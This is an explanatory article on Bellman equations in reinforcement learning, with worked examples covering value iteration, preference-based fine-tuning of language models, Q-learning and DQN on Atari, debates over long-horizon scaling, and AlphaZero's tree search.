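# Bellman Equations in Reinforcement Learning and in Fine-Tuning from Preferences

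## Value functions, Bellman equations and preference data

A Bellman equation expresses how good a situation is in terms of how good the next possible situations are. It is central to dynamic programming, the mathematics of making decisions in sequence, and to reinforcement learning, in which a computer program uses a numerical reward to improve its decisions by trial and error. Richard Bellman presented the theory of dynamic programming to the American Mathematical Society in September 1953, in an address published as *The Theory of Dynamic Programming* (1954). His paper *A Markovian decision process* (1957), which grew out of a problem about replacing industrial equipment, gave the framework its current name, the Markov decision process. Programs that play video games and board games rely on the equation, and it also plays a less obvious part in training language models on human judgements.

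### Decisions, rewards and values

A Markov decision process (MDP) describes a decision problem that unfolds in steps. At each step, the decision-maker takes an action a in the current state s and receives a numerical reward r(s,a). The process then moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′|s,a). "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. In one of Bellman's examples, a single fragile machine digs for gold in two mines, Anaconda and Bonanza. While the machine works, the state is the amount of gold left in each mine, the action is the choice of mine for the next dig, and the reward is the gold that comes up. Each dig may wreck the machine, which ends the process.

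A policy π is the rule by which the decision-maker acts, with π(a|s) the probability of taking action a in state s. Following a policy from some starting state produces a trajectory, one complete run of states and actions. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, with later ones usually counting for less:

return = r(s₀,a₀) + γ r(s₁,a₁) + γ² r(s₂,a₂) + …

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, call 1/(1−γ) the effective horizon, since it measures how far ahead rewards still matter. At γ = 0.99 it is 100 steps, and a reward loses half its weight after about 69. Discounting also keeps the return finite when the process never ends. If no reward exceeds 1, the return cannot exceed 1/(1−γ). In the gold-mine problem, the chance that the machine survives has the same effect as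 a discount factor, because the machine may not last long enough to reach gold that is many digs away.

The value V^π(s) is the expected return from state s when the decision-maker follows policy π. The action value Q^π(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following π afterwards. The advantage, Q^π(s,a) − V^π(s), measures how much better action a is than the policy's average in state s. Since V^π(s) is the average of Q^π(s,a) over the actions π chooses, the advantages in any state average to zero under π.

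### The two Bellman equations

The return from any point is the next reward plus γ times the return from the point after that. Take the expectation of both sides. By the Markov restriction, the expected return from s′ onwards is V^π(s′) whatever happened earlier, and so

V^π(s) = Σ_a π(a|s) [ r(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) V^π(s′) ].

This is the Bellman equation for a fixed policy. Each state has one such equation, which is linear and has unknown values on both sides. Given P and r, a computer can solve these equations together as a linear system.

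For the best possible policy, a maximum takes the place of the average over actions:

V*(s) = max_a [ r(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) V*(s′) ].

The expression in brackets is Q*(s,a), so the equation can be written in terms of action values as Q*(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) max_a′ Q*(s′,a′). An agent that has Q* can act optimally without looking ahead by choosing the action with the highest Q* value in each state.

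The principle of optimality justifies the maximum in the Bellman optimality equation. In Bellman's formulation, whatever the first decision was, the remaining decisions of an optimal policy must be optimal for the state that results from it. If they were not, the decision-maker could switch to a better continuation without changing the first decision, and the total return would rise, so the original policy would not have been optimal. The switch is possible because the future depends only on the present state, and it raises the total because the return is a sum.

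The alternative Bellman had in mind was to list every possible sequence of decisions and compare the results. Twenty decisions with ten options each make 10²⁰ sequences, a number that, in Bellman's words, "occasionally makes even a modern computing machine cringe". Bellman's remedy was to require less information than a whole plan made in advance. A rule that gives the right decision for whatever state comes up is enough, and the problem at each stage is then only as large as the choice at that stage.

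For the gold mines the equation looks like this. Let a dig in Anaconda succeed with probability p and bring up a fraction c of the gold x that is there, and let q, d and y be the same quantities for Bonanza. The most gold one can expect is

f(x,y) = max { p[cx + f((1−c)x, y)], q[dy + f(x, (1−d)y)] }.

Bellman reported that the solution is to always dig where the ratio of immediate expected gain to immediate expected loss is higher. He added that this intuitive rule fails in more complicated decision problems. In general, no such shortcut exists, and one has to solve the recursion itself.

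### Backward induction and repeated backups

When the process lasts a fixed number of steps, the values can be computed by backward induction. The value after the last step is zero because no rewards remain, so the values at the last step depend only on the immediate reward. These are used to compute the values at the step before, and so on back to the start. Backward induction visits each state once per step and needs no discount factor, because a finite number of rewards has a finite sum.

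A process that never ends has no last step from which to work backward. The usual method, value iteration, starts with an arbitrary guess for every state's value and repeatedly puts the guesses into the right-hand side of the equation to get new ones. Updating a state's value from the values of its successors is called a backup. For example, if a single state has one action, which gives a reward of 1 and leads back to the same state, and γ = 0.9, then the equation is V = 1 + 0.9V and the solution is 10. Starting from 0, the backups give 1, then 1.9, then 2.71. Each backup multiplies the distance to the solution by 0.9, so it shrinks from 10 to 9, 8.1 and 7.29.

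The same thing happens with any number of states. Take two different sets of guesses and let D be the largest gap between them in any state. For each action, a backup adds the same reward to both sets, so the rewards cancel and the new gap is γ times an average of the old gaps over the possible next states. That average is no larger than D because, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) puts it, "averaging can never enlarge the biggest coordinate". Taking the maximum over actions doesn't enlarge the gap either, because the maxima of two lists differ by at most the largest difference between corresponding entries. The new gap is therefore at most γD in every state. Such an operation is called a contraction. If one of the two sets is the true values, which a backup leaves unchanged, then each backup multiplies the largest error by at most γ. So only one solution exists,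 and the error after k rounds is at most γ^k times the error at the start. Chen and colleagues give the full proof of this bound. Cutting the error to a hundredth takes at most 44 rounds at γ = 0.9 and 459 at γ = 0.99. These limits don't depend on the number of states, although every round has to go through all of them.

The argument fails at γ = 1. For the state that gives a reward of 1 forever, the equation becomes V = 1 + V, which has no solution. If the reward is 0, the equation is V = V, which every number satisfies. Undiscounted problems therefore need some guarantee that the process ends.

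Bellman also suggested working on the policy instead of the values, because the policy is what one ultimately wants. The modern version, policy iteration, computes Q^π for the current policy, switches in every state to the action with the highest Q^π, and repeats. The policy never gets worse between rounds, and its values approach the optimum at least as fast as the γ^k bound guarantees.

All these procedures assume that someone knows P and r and has the time to visit every state.

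### Text generation as a decision process

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. In the token-level decision process, the state is the prompt plus the text written so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the language model, which assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The episode ends when the model produces a special end-of-text token.

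Transitions in text generation are deterministic, because appending a given token to a text always produces the same longer text. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), an analysis of how developers train language models on human feedback, lists this among the special properties of the process. With deterministic transitions, the Bellman equation needs no sum over next states and becomes Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γV(s′), where s′ is the text s followed by the token a. Developers also don't have to estimate the transition probabilities P from data, which is a large part of the work in other applications.

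The states also form a tree. Each text contains its whole history, so it can be reached only from the text without its last token. In chess, by contrast, two orders of moves can lead to the same position, and whatever a player has worked out about that position applies to both. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, describe language tasks as "tree shaped and deterministic" and therefore simpler than the settings researchers generally assume. But the tree is enormous. By their figure, Meta's Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, which makes more than 10⁵¹⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens. Backward induction would give the exact answer, but it is impossible to run on a tree this large, so any practical method has to estimate the values of new texts from the few it has processed.

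The reward usually comes only at the last token of a response. *TLCR* (2024) writes this standard arrangement as r_t = R(x,y) at the last token and 0 at all earlier ones, where x is the prompt and y the finished response. *MT-RewardTree* (2025) describes the same terminal reward in machine translation, where it reflects whether the whole translation is right. (Training normally adds a penalty at each token for departing from the model as it was before fine-tuning.) Such a reward is easy to define but hard to learn from, because a single score for 300 words doesn't show which words contributed to it. *TLCR* and *DPO Meets PPO* (2024) address this by giving each token its own reward.

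The discount factor γ is normally 1, as both *The Alignment Ceiling* (2023) and Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, note. At γ = 0.99, the score for a 500-token response would count for less than one hundredth at the first token, and a short answer would beat an equally good long one just by being short. Leaving out the discount is safe as long as every response ends. With γ = 1 and a reward only at the end, the Bellman equation reduces to Q(s,a) = V(s′) for every token except the last, so the value of choosing a token equals the value of the text with that token added.

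One can also treat the whole response as a single action, so that the model sees a prompt, chooses a response and collects its reward. Researchers call this a contextual bandit, and *The Alignment Ceiling* describes training from human feedback in these terms. Because there is no next state, the Bellman equation has no recursive term, and the action value of a response is simply its reward, Q(x,y) = r(x,y). Each response has the same reward in this formulation as in the token-level one. Each policy also has the same average reward in both, because the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. However, only the token-level formulation assigns a value to an unfinished response. In practice, developers have mixed the two by fitting the reward to whole responses, as in a bandit, and then running a training algorithm that estimates values token by token, which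 Rafailov and colleagues call a contradiction.

### A two-token example

An example small enough to solve by hand illustrates the difference. A model writes exactly two tokens, each of them A or B. The reference model, which is the model before fine-tuning, picks A or B as the first token with probability 0.5 each. After A, it picks A with probability 0.9 and B with 0.1. After B, it picks each with probability 0.5. The reward comes after the second token, and γ = 1.

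| Output | Reward | Probability under the reference model |
|---|---|---|
| AA | 0 | 0.45 |
| AB | 2 | 0.05 |
| BA | 1 | 0.25 |
| BB | 1 | 0.25 |

Backward induction starts with the second token. After A, the choice is between 0 and 2, so V*(A) = 2. After B, both tokens lead to 1, so V*(B) = 1. The first token is therefore a choice between A, with value 2, and B, with value 1. The best first token is A, the best output is AB, and the value of the empty text is 2.

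The equation for a fixed policy gives different results when the policy is the reference model. After A, that model writes another A with probability 0.9 and gets no reward, so its value there is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. Its value after B is 1, and its value at the start is the average of the two, 0.6. The advantage of A as a first token is therefore 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4, and that of B is 1 − 0.6 = +0.4. So B is the better first token if the reference model finishes the text, even though A is better if an optimal policy does.

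Policy iteration moves from one answer to the other in two rounds. In the first round, it switches to the actions with the highest value under the reference model, which are B as the first token and B after A. The new policy starts with B and earns a reward of 1. Although it never chooses A first, it would now follow A with B, so the value of A under this policy rises to 2. In the second round, the first token therefore switches to A.

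Treated as a bandit, the problem has four actions with rewards 0, 2, 1 and 1, so we can find the best action by comparing the four rewards. But 10⁵¹⁰ responses are too many to list and compare this way.

### From comparisons to rewards

In a game, the rules determine the reward. Summaries and advice have no ready-made numerical reward, so developers ask people to compare responses instead. In an example from Zeng and colleagues, the prompt concerns a student whose professor has written about a late assignment. One response proposes a polite apology with an explanation and a new date. The other advises the student to say that they were busy and that professors have to deal with it. An annotator marks the first as better. The prompt, the preferred response and the rejected response together form a preference pair. Such pairs typically cost less to collect than good answers written by experts.

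To get from pairs to scores, developers use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(x,y) is the score of response y to prompt x, then

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp r(x,y₁) / [exp r(x,y₁) + exp r(x,y₂)] = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and passes through one half at z = 0. Only the difference between the scores matters. One way to arrive at the formula is to suppose that a judge perceives each score with some random error added and picks whichever looks higher at that moment. If the errors are independent and follow a particular bell-like curve, the standard Gumbel distribution, the logistic function comes out exactly. In the toy case, judges of this kind would prefer AB to BA with probability σ(1), or 73%, and AB to AA with probability σ(2), or 88%. Between BA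 and BB they would toss a coin.

Fitting runs the formula in the other direction. If 73% of judges prefer AB to BA, the scores must lie about 1 apart. Real data seldom contain many verdicts on the same pair, so developers train a network, the reward model, to give a score to any prompt and response. For each pair the training loss is

−log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected)),

and training minimises its average over the data. A pair to which the model gives equal scores costs 0.69. If the preferred response is ahead by 1 the cost falls to 0.31, and if it is behind by 1 the cost rises to 1.31. The push on the gap between the two scores equals the probability that the model still gives to the wrong verdict, so pairs that it already orders correctly by a wide margin hardly move it.

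Zeng and colleagues point out that the fitted scores are not unique unless one fixes the score of some reference response. Adding 5 to every reward in the toy case does not change any of the predicted preferences. Backward induction now gives V*(A) = 7 and V*(B) = 6, so A is still the best first token. But the added constant can differ between prompts, so a 7 on one prompt and a 6 on another are no evidence about which response is better. The formula also requires that a single score per response account for all the comparisons, which is impossible if preferences are cyclic.

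Rafailov and colleagues, like *DPO Meets PPO*, apply the formula to the token-level process by replacing a response's score with the sum of its token rewards. With a terminal reward, the sum has only one nonzero term, and the two versions coincide. With rewards at every token, comparisons between finished responses depend only on the totals. For example, the 2 points for AB could come entirely from the last token, or 1 could come from each token. In the second case, the final A of AA must have a reward of -1 to keep that response's total at 0. An annotator who sees only complete outputs could not tell the two cases apart.

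## Q-learning and the Atari network: learning values from sampled steps

A game-playing program or a robot usually has no table of transition probabilities. It can only act and observe the result. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in a 1989 Cambridge thesis, solves the Bellman optimality equation from this kind of experience. After taking action a in state s, the program knows the reward r and the state s′ that followed. It then makes the update

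Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ max_a′ Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ],

where the learning rate α is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose that the current estimate is 2, the reward is 1, γ is 0.9 and the best action in s′ has an estimated value of 5. The target is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, which is 3.5 above the current estimate. With α = 0.1, the program moves a tenth of the way and the new estimate is 2.35.

A single step is a noisy substitute for the average over next states in the Bellman equation, since s′ may be an unusually good or bad outcome. But over many visits each s′ occurs with frequency P(s′|s,a), so small updates average over the next states without the program estimating P. The computer scientist Mark Humphrys recommends a separate learning rate α for each state and action, which falls as visits accumulate. If α is 1/n on the nth visit, the estimate is the plain average of all the targets so far.

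The difference of 3.5 is the temporal-difference error, or TD error. Temporal-difference learning covers all methods that correct an estimate using a later estimate from the same trajectory, which is called bootstrapping. Monte Carlo estimation instead waits for the trajectory to end and uses the return the program actually received. This return contains no estimation error, but it varies a lot because it depends on every random event in the trajectory.

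The two-token example from the previous section shows the effect of the maximum. All estimates start at 0, and α is 1, which is safe because the transitions are deterministic. The program first writes AB and earns 2. It sets the value of B after A to 2, but the value of A as a first token stays at 0 because the program updated it before the reward arrived. Next it writes AA and earns nothing. The target for the first A is now the best value available after A, which is 2, so the value of A as a first token rises to 2 even though this response earned no reward. The new value is correct because an optimal writer would have continued with B.

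Singh and colleagues call a method off-policy if it may update values using hypothetical actions, meaning ones the program did not take. An on-policy method uses only what happened under the current policy. Because Q-learning is off-policy, it can learn from old data, other programs or people. The example also shows a drawback of one-step updates, since the reward moved back only one step per response.

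### The convergence theorem

Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the estimates converge to Q* with probability 1 if rewards are bounded and the program keeps trying every action in every state and stores a separate number for each state-action pair. The learning rates for each pair must also have an infinite sum, and their squares a finite sum, as is true of the rates 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The infinite sum lets an estimate move as far as it needs to from a bad starting value, and the finite sum of squares makes the noise die out. With a constant rate of 0.1, the estimates would keep fluctuating wherever outcomes are random.

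The theorem holds because each update is, on average, a partial backup, so the contraction argument still applies, and the falling learning rates remove the sampling noise. The theorem doesn't require the agent to play well during training. A common way to choose actions is the ε-greedy rule, which takes a random action with probability ε and the action with the highest estimate otherwise.

Large problems violate the condition that each state-action pair has its own number. When the state is a picture of a screen, few states recur exactly, so a program has to generalise from the screens it has seen to similar ones.

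### The Deep Q-Network

In 2013, Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind replaced the table with a neural network that played Atari video games from the screen image. In their paper, *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the network beat earlier learning methods on six of seven games and an expert human player on three. The better-known version, in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (2015), used the same architecture and settings for 49 games.

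The input to the Deep Q-Network (DQN) was the last four frames, reduced to 84 by 84 grey pixels. A single frame doesn't reveal which way a ball is moving, so it would not satisfy the Markov restriction. Three convolutional layers, which detect local patterns in an image, fed a layer of 512 units. The output was one value for each of up to 18 joystick actions, so a single pass through the network gave every number needed for the maximum. Training reduced the squared TD error

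( r + γ max_a′ Q_old(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) )²,

in which Q_old is an earlier copy of the network.

That copy, the target network, was one of two techniques that kept training stable. Unlike changing one entry in a table, raising a network's value for one screen also raises its values for similar screens, and the next screen is usually very similar. Without the copy, the target would therefore rise along with the estimate. DeepMind refreshed the copy only every 10,000 updates, so the network had a fixed target in between.

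The other device, the replay buffer, stored the last million steps, and each update used 32 of them drawn at random. Consecutive frames are almost identical, so a network that trains on them in order fits the current stretch of play and gets worse at everything else. The policy also affects the data. If it starts to choose left more often, the new frames will soon come mostly from the left side of the screen. Drawing at random from a long history weakens both effects and lets the program use each step several times.

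DeepMind measured the contribution of each device by removing it:

| Game score | Both devices | No target network | No replay buffer | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 317 | 241 | 10 | 3 |
| Seaquest | 2,894 | 823 | 1,003 | 276 |

Each network in the main experiment trained on 50 million frames, or about 38 days of play. The professional games tester used for comparison practiced each game for about two hours. On a scale where random play is 0 and the tester is 100, DQN scored above 75 on 29 of the 49 games. It scored 1,327 on Breakout and 0 on Montezuma's Revenge, where a player must make a long series of correct moves before scoring any points. Random exploration almost never gets that far, so 38 days of play did not come close to meeting the condition that the program tries everything again and again.

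### How values can grow without limit

DQN succeeded even though the convergence theorem does not cover networks. Researchers call the problem the "deadly triad" of function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy data (Abraham, Shi and Finn, *Long-Horizon Q-Learning*, 2026). Function approximation means computing values from shared parameters instead of storing each one separately. In 1995, Leemon Baird published a small example in which the three together make the estimates diverge.

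In a common version of the example, six outer states and one central state all give a reward of 0, so every true value is 0. The policy under evaluation always moves to the centre. The program estimates the value of outer state i as w₀ + 2wᵢ and that of the centre as 2w₀ + w₇, so setting all the weights to zero would make every estimate correct. Here γ is 0.99, w₇ starts at 10 and every other weight starts at 1. The initial estimated values are therefore 3 for each outer state and 12 for the centre.

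The target for every state is 0.99 × 12 = 11.88. Each outer state's value is 8.88 below the target, and the centre's is 0.12 above it. If the data contain all seven states equally often, six large upward corrections and one tiny downward correction act on the shared weight w₀. After one round at a learning rate of 0.01, w₀ has risen from 1 to 1.53. The value of the centre is now 13.06, further from the truth than before, so the targets are higher in the next round and the values keep growing forever.

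Removing any one of the three ingredients stops the growth. With a table, correcting the outer states would not affect the centre, whose value would shrink by the factor γ in each backup. With Monte Carlo returns instead of bootstrapping, every target would be 0. If the data came from the policy itself, the program would move to the centre and stay there, and only the small downward corrections would remain. The contraction argument still holds for the backup in Baird's example, but not for the next step, in which the program fits shared weights to the new targets and can enlarge the errors that the backup reduced.

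DQN uses all three ingredients: function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy learning. Its replay buffer makes the data more off-policy, since old steps come from old policies. The target network slows the feedback between estimates and targets, but it eventually copies the main network's errors. Practitioners therefore rely on experience showing that a given design is usually stable.

### The maximum of noisy estimates

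Even when training is stable, taking the maximum over noisy estimates in the Bellman equation gives a value that is too high on average. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and each estimate is wrong by +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of the other. The higher estimate is +1 unless both errors are negative, which happens a quarter of the time. Its average is therefore ¾ × 1 + ¼ × (−1) = 0.5, even though each estimate is right on average. With ten such actions, the average maximum is 0.998.

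Bootstrapping then passes this maximisation bias to earlier states. If every state had two actions with fresh errors of this size, a bias b shared by all states would satisfy b = γ(b + 0.5). At γ = 0.99, b is 49.5, about a hundred times the error from a single maximum.

Hado van Hasselt's double Q-learning (2010) keeps two separate estimates of every action value, using one to choose the action and the other to value it. In the example, the second estimate has an independent error that averages zero whichever action is chosen, so the bias disappears. When the actions differ in value, the bias can be negative. If the true values are 1 and 0, with the same errors as before, the ordinary maximum averages 1.25, which is 0.25 too high. The double estimate averages 0.75, which is 0.25 too low, because the worse action is chosen a quarter of the time.

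For Atari, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2016) used the current network to choose the action and the target network to estimate that action's value. The target network is an earlier copy of the current one, so their errors are not independent and some bias remains. Even so, the median score over the 49 games rose from 93.5 to 114.7 on the scale where the human tester is 100.

### Long horizons

Researchers still dispute whether Q-learning improves with more data and larger networks, as language models have. In the essay *Q-learning is not yet scalable*, the Berkeley researcher Seohong Park argues that current versions do not scale to problems that require more than about 100 meaningful decisions. Park's claim is only about "depth", the ability to solve longer and harder problems, and not about "width", the ability to solve many problems of similar difficulty.

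Part of the essay's evidence is that the best-known successes of reinforcement learning, in Go and in language models, did not use one-step temporal-difference learning. This is weak evidence on its own because, as Park points out, fresh data are easy to collect in those domains, so developers have less need of a method that can reuse old data. Reuse would help much more in robotics, where a person may have to reset the machine after each attempt.

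The stronger argument is that errors add up. Each Q-learning target contains an estimate that was itself fitted to a target containing another estimate, and so on to the end of the task. If every TD error is at most ε, the error in the values can be as large as ε/(1−γ), which is 100ε at γ = 0.99 and 1,000ε at γ = 0.999. The values can therefore be badly wrong even when the training loss is low.

Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, tested this on an artificial combination lock. The lock has between 256 and 4,096 states in a row. In each state one of two actions moves the program forward, and the other sends it back to the start. They compared ordinary DQN with a version that uses n-step targets,

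r₀ + γ r₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹ rₙ₋₁ + γⁿ max_a Q(sₙ,a),

with n = 64. A chain of 4,096 steps then needs 64 backups in a row instead of 4,096. The two versions had similar TD errors, but one-step DQN had much larger errors in its values, and these grew with distance from the goal. Its success rate also fell faster as the lock got longer. Larger networks and lower learning rates helped little or not at all. Both versions used double Q-learning, so that remedy for maximisation bias did not prevent the accumulation.

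The same team then trained simulated robots on fixed datasets of up to a billion steps, about 1,000 times the usual size. The tasks were to solve button puzzles with a robot arm, rearrange eight cubes, and walk a humanoid through a giant maze. The baseline, SAC+BC, is a relative of Q-learning for continuous movements that penalizes departures from the actions in the data. On the smaller puzzle, SAC+BC succeeded 17% of the time with a million steps of data and 16% with a billion. It also failed to master the tasks with a network of 591 million parameters, 35 times the original size.

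| Success rate (%) | One-step SAC+BC | n-step SAC+BC | Double SHARSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzle, 20 buttons (1 billion steps) | 16 | 71 | 98 |
| Puzzle, 24 buttons (1 billion steps) | 16 | 36 | 72 |
| Eight cubes (1 billion steps) | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| Humanoid maze (100 million steps) | 36 | 91 | 68 |

The n-step version used n = 25 for the puzzles and 50 elsewhere. Double SHARSA, the team's own method, also splits the policy into one part that chooses a subgoal and another that moves towards it. It estimates the value of the behaviour in the data without taking a maximum, and picks the best of 32 candidates when it acts. This is roughly one round of policy iteration.

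These results support the claim about horizons for the puzzles and the maze, but not for the cubes, where n-step targets left the success rate at zero. A two-part policy that imitated the data, without a value function, reached 27% on the cubes. The main difficulty there seems to be representing a long plan, which better values do not fix.

### Predictable scaling on shorter tasks

Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably*, reach a conclusion that sounds like the opposite of Park's. They studied three algorithms on 12 simulated control tasks and varied the updates-to-data ratio σ, the number of training updates per step of new experience. The data needed to reach a given score followed

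D(σ) ≈ D_min + (β/σ)^α,

where D_min, β and α are fitted constants (α here is an exponent, not a learning rate). More computation per step thus reduces the need for data, but never below D_min. The best batch size and learning rate also fell predictably as σ rose. Curves fitted to small budgets gave good settings for the two largest budgets, which the team had left out of the fit.

Most of the conflict comes from differences in what the two teams measured. Rybkin and colleagues asked how much data and computation a program needs to reach an achievable score, while Park's team asked whether it can reach a high score at all on much longer tasks. Performance can be predictable without being high, as when a success rate stays near 16% however much data is added. Rybkin and colleagues also let the program collect new experience during training, so it could try actions with inflated values and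 correct those values, whereas Park's programs had to learn from a fixed dataset. Rybkin and colleagues used relatively small models, and they list larger models and fixed datasets as future work.

Papers disagree more directly about the effect of network size. *Stop Regressing* (2024) notes that adding parameters can make value-based programs worse. It replaces the squared error with a classification loss, so the network predicts a probability for each of many ranges of value. This raised scores by about 30% in one Atari experiment and made larger networks reliably more useful in another. Park's team tried the same kind of loss early on and saw no significant improvement on the long robot tasks. *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL* (2025) finds that each model size has a largest useful batch, beyond which overfitting gets worse, and that larger models tolerate larger batches.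 A failed attempt to scale up may therefore reflect poor settings. But Park's team varied batch size, learning rate and training time, and found gains only in the maze, not on the other three tasks.

### Shorter chains of backups and their costs

A drawback of the n-step target is that it credits the first action with the results of whatever the data-collecting policy did next, good or bad. In the two-token example, suppose that the data come from the reference model, which follows A with another A 90% of the time. A two-step target for the first token is then usually 0 and averages 0.2, although the optimal value is 2. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) formalizes this kind of worry and describes three ways that shortening the horizon can make the optimal policy impossible to identify. Park's team acknowledges that n-step methods assume near-optimal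 behaviour within each short segment.

*Transitive RL* (Park, Oberai and colleagues, 2025) shortens the chain in another way for goal-reaching tasks. If the shortest route from s to g takes d steps, its value is defined as γ^d. The value of going through a midpoint is then the product of the values of the two halves. In the best case, repeatedly joining halves covers 4,096 steps in 12 rounds. On the 20-button puzzle, the method succeeded 97% of the time, against 19% for one-step learning and 47% for Monte Carlo estimation. In the maze, it tied with Monte Carlo at 79%. However, it assumes deterministic transitions, and nobody has yet extended it to general rewards.

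Abraham and colleagues keep the one-step target and add a check over longer sequences of steps. An optimal policy must do at least as well as following the recorded actions for several steps and acting optimally afterwards. If the recorded rewards plus a later value exceed the current estimate, a penalty pushes the estimate up. If they fall short, this penalty is zero, so bad recorded actions do not lower the estimate. In the two-token example, the data AA would not change a correct estimate of 2. A second penalty pushes a later value down when it would imply that acting optimally from an earlier state was worse than following the recorded actions. Both penalties reuse numbers that the program has already computed for the one-step update.

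They report that this method beats one-step and n-step learning on a range of robot tasks, with similar running time. In the giant humanoid maze, their n-step baseline got worse as n grew, whereas Park's team had seen a large gain from n = 50. The experiments differ in their data and in how the program turns values into actions, so the best n evidently depends on more than the length of the task.

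The one-sided penalty can also make estimates too high when outcomes are random. If a recorded sequence pays +1 or −1 by chance and its true value is 0, the lucky runs push the estimate up and the unlucky ones have no effect. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge a bias of this kind. Like maximisation bias, it comes from treating a lucky sample as evidence of what an optimal policy could achieve.

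## AlphaZero: Bellman backups inside a search tree

To choose a move, a chess program needs values only for the current position and the positions that could follow from it. Because it knows the rules, it can generate them itself. Search is dynamic programming restricted to these positions.

*Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Shah, Xie and Xu, 2019) describes tree search as value iteration for a single state. Applying the Bellman optimality equation H times from the current state gives a tree of possible futures H steps deep. If the value estimates at the bottom are wrong by at most ε₀, backing them up to the top leaves an error of at most γ^H ε₀, by the same contraction argument as before. Board games have no discount, so this bound does not shrink with depth, but some branches reach the end of the game, where the rules give the exact value.

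The tree is usually too big to build in full. With 30 legal moves per position, looking ten moves ahead means about 590 trillion final positions. Kocsis and Szepesvári (2006) point out in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning* that if a program can rule out half the actions at every level, a search of depth ten takes about a thousandth of the work. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) becomes selective gradually. It runs many simulations from the current position and uses the results of earlier ones to decide where the next one goes.

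### One simulation

AlphaZero, which DeepMind presented in December 2017, plays chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). Silver, Hubert and colleagues adapted it from AlphaGo Zero, an earlier program that played only Go, and described it in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). Both programs use a neural network that takes a position s and outputs a probability P(s,a) for each move a, called the prior, and a value v, which estimates the outcome of the game. For each move in the search tree, AlphaZero also stores a visit count N(s,a) and an average value Q(s,a).

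A simulation has four steps. In the selection step, the program starts at the current position and repeatedly follows the move with the highest score

Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a)),

where N(s) is the total number of visits to all moves from s, and the constant c sets the amount of exploration. The second term is a bonus for moves that the network considers likely but the search has rarely tried. Selection ends at a position that the program has not yet evaluated. The expansion step adds branches for that position's legal moves, with all counts at zero. In the evaluation step, the network supplies their priors and the value v. If the game is over, the rules supply the outcome instead. Finally, the backup step goes back along the path, adds 1 to each visit count and includes v in each average. In a two-player game the sign of v alternates from level to level, because what is good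 for one player is bad for the other.

Suppose that a position has 16 visits and two possible moves, and that c is 1.5.

| | Q | Prior | Visits | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 0.50 | 0.6 | 11 | 1.5 × 0.6 × 4/12 = 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Action 2 | 0.45 | 0.4 | 5 | 1.5 × 0.4 × 4/6 = 0.40 | 0.85 |

The program follows action 2 because that action has had fewer visits, even though its average value and prior are both lower. If this simulation ends at a leaf with a value of 0.8 for the player choosing here, the new average for action 2 is (5 × 0.45 + 0.8)/6, or about 0.51. The scores are now 0.81 for action 1 and 0.86 for action 2, so the next simulation to reach this position also takes action 2.

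In match play, AlphaZero then makes the move with the most visits. The visit count is more reliable than Q because a rarely visited move can have a high average by luck.

### Why an average approaches the maximum

The Bellman optimality equation takes the maximum over actions, but the backup in MCTS takes an average over visits, including visits to bad moves. The average approaches the maximum as the search continues because bad moves receive a shrinking share of the visits.

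The two-token example shows this. Suppose the search starts from the text A, where a second A earns 0 and B earns 2, and uses the reference model's probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 as priors. Rewards are rescaled to between 0 and 1, c stays at 1.5, and ties go to the more likely token. The search tries A nine times before it first tries B. After these ten visits, the average on the original scale is 0.2, the value of this text under the reference model. The search then picks B 48 times in a row, which raises the average to 1.69 after 58 visits. After 10,000 visits, the average is about 1.97, close to the optimal value of 2.

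Under the selection rule, an action whose value is Δ below the best one stops being competitive once its bonus drops below Δ, which happens after about cP√N/Δ visits. Each of those visits adds Δ less to the total than a visit to the best action would, so together they lower the average over all N visits by about cP/√N, whatever the size of Δ.

This calculation assumes that the values one level down are exact, but in a deeper tree they are averages that change as the search goes on. Kocsis and Szepesvári analyzed this case for UCT, an algorithm that has no prior and uses a bonus proportional to √(ln N(s)/N(s,a)). For problems with a fixed number of steps, finitely many actions and bounded rewards, they proved that the average at the root converges to the optimal value and that the probability of choosing a wrong action there goes to zero. Their proof works upward from the leaves, showing that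 if the averages at one level converge fast enough, so do those at the level above.

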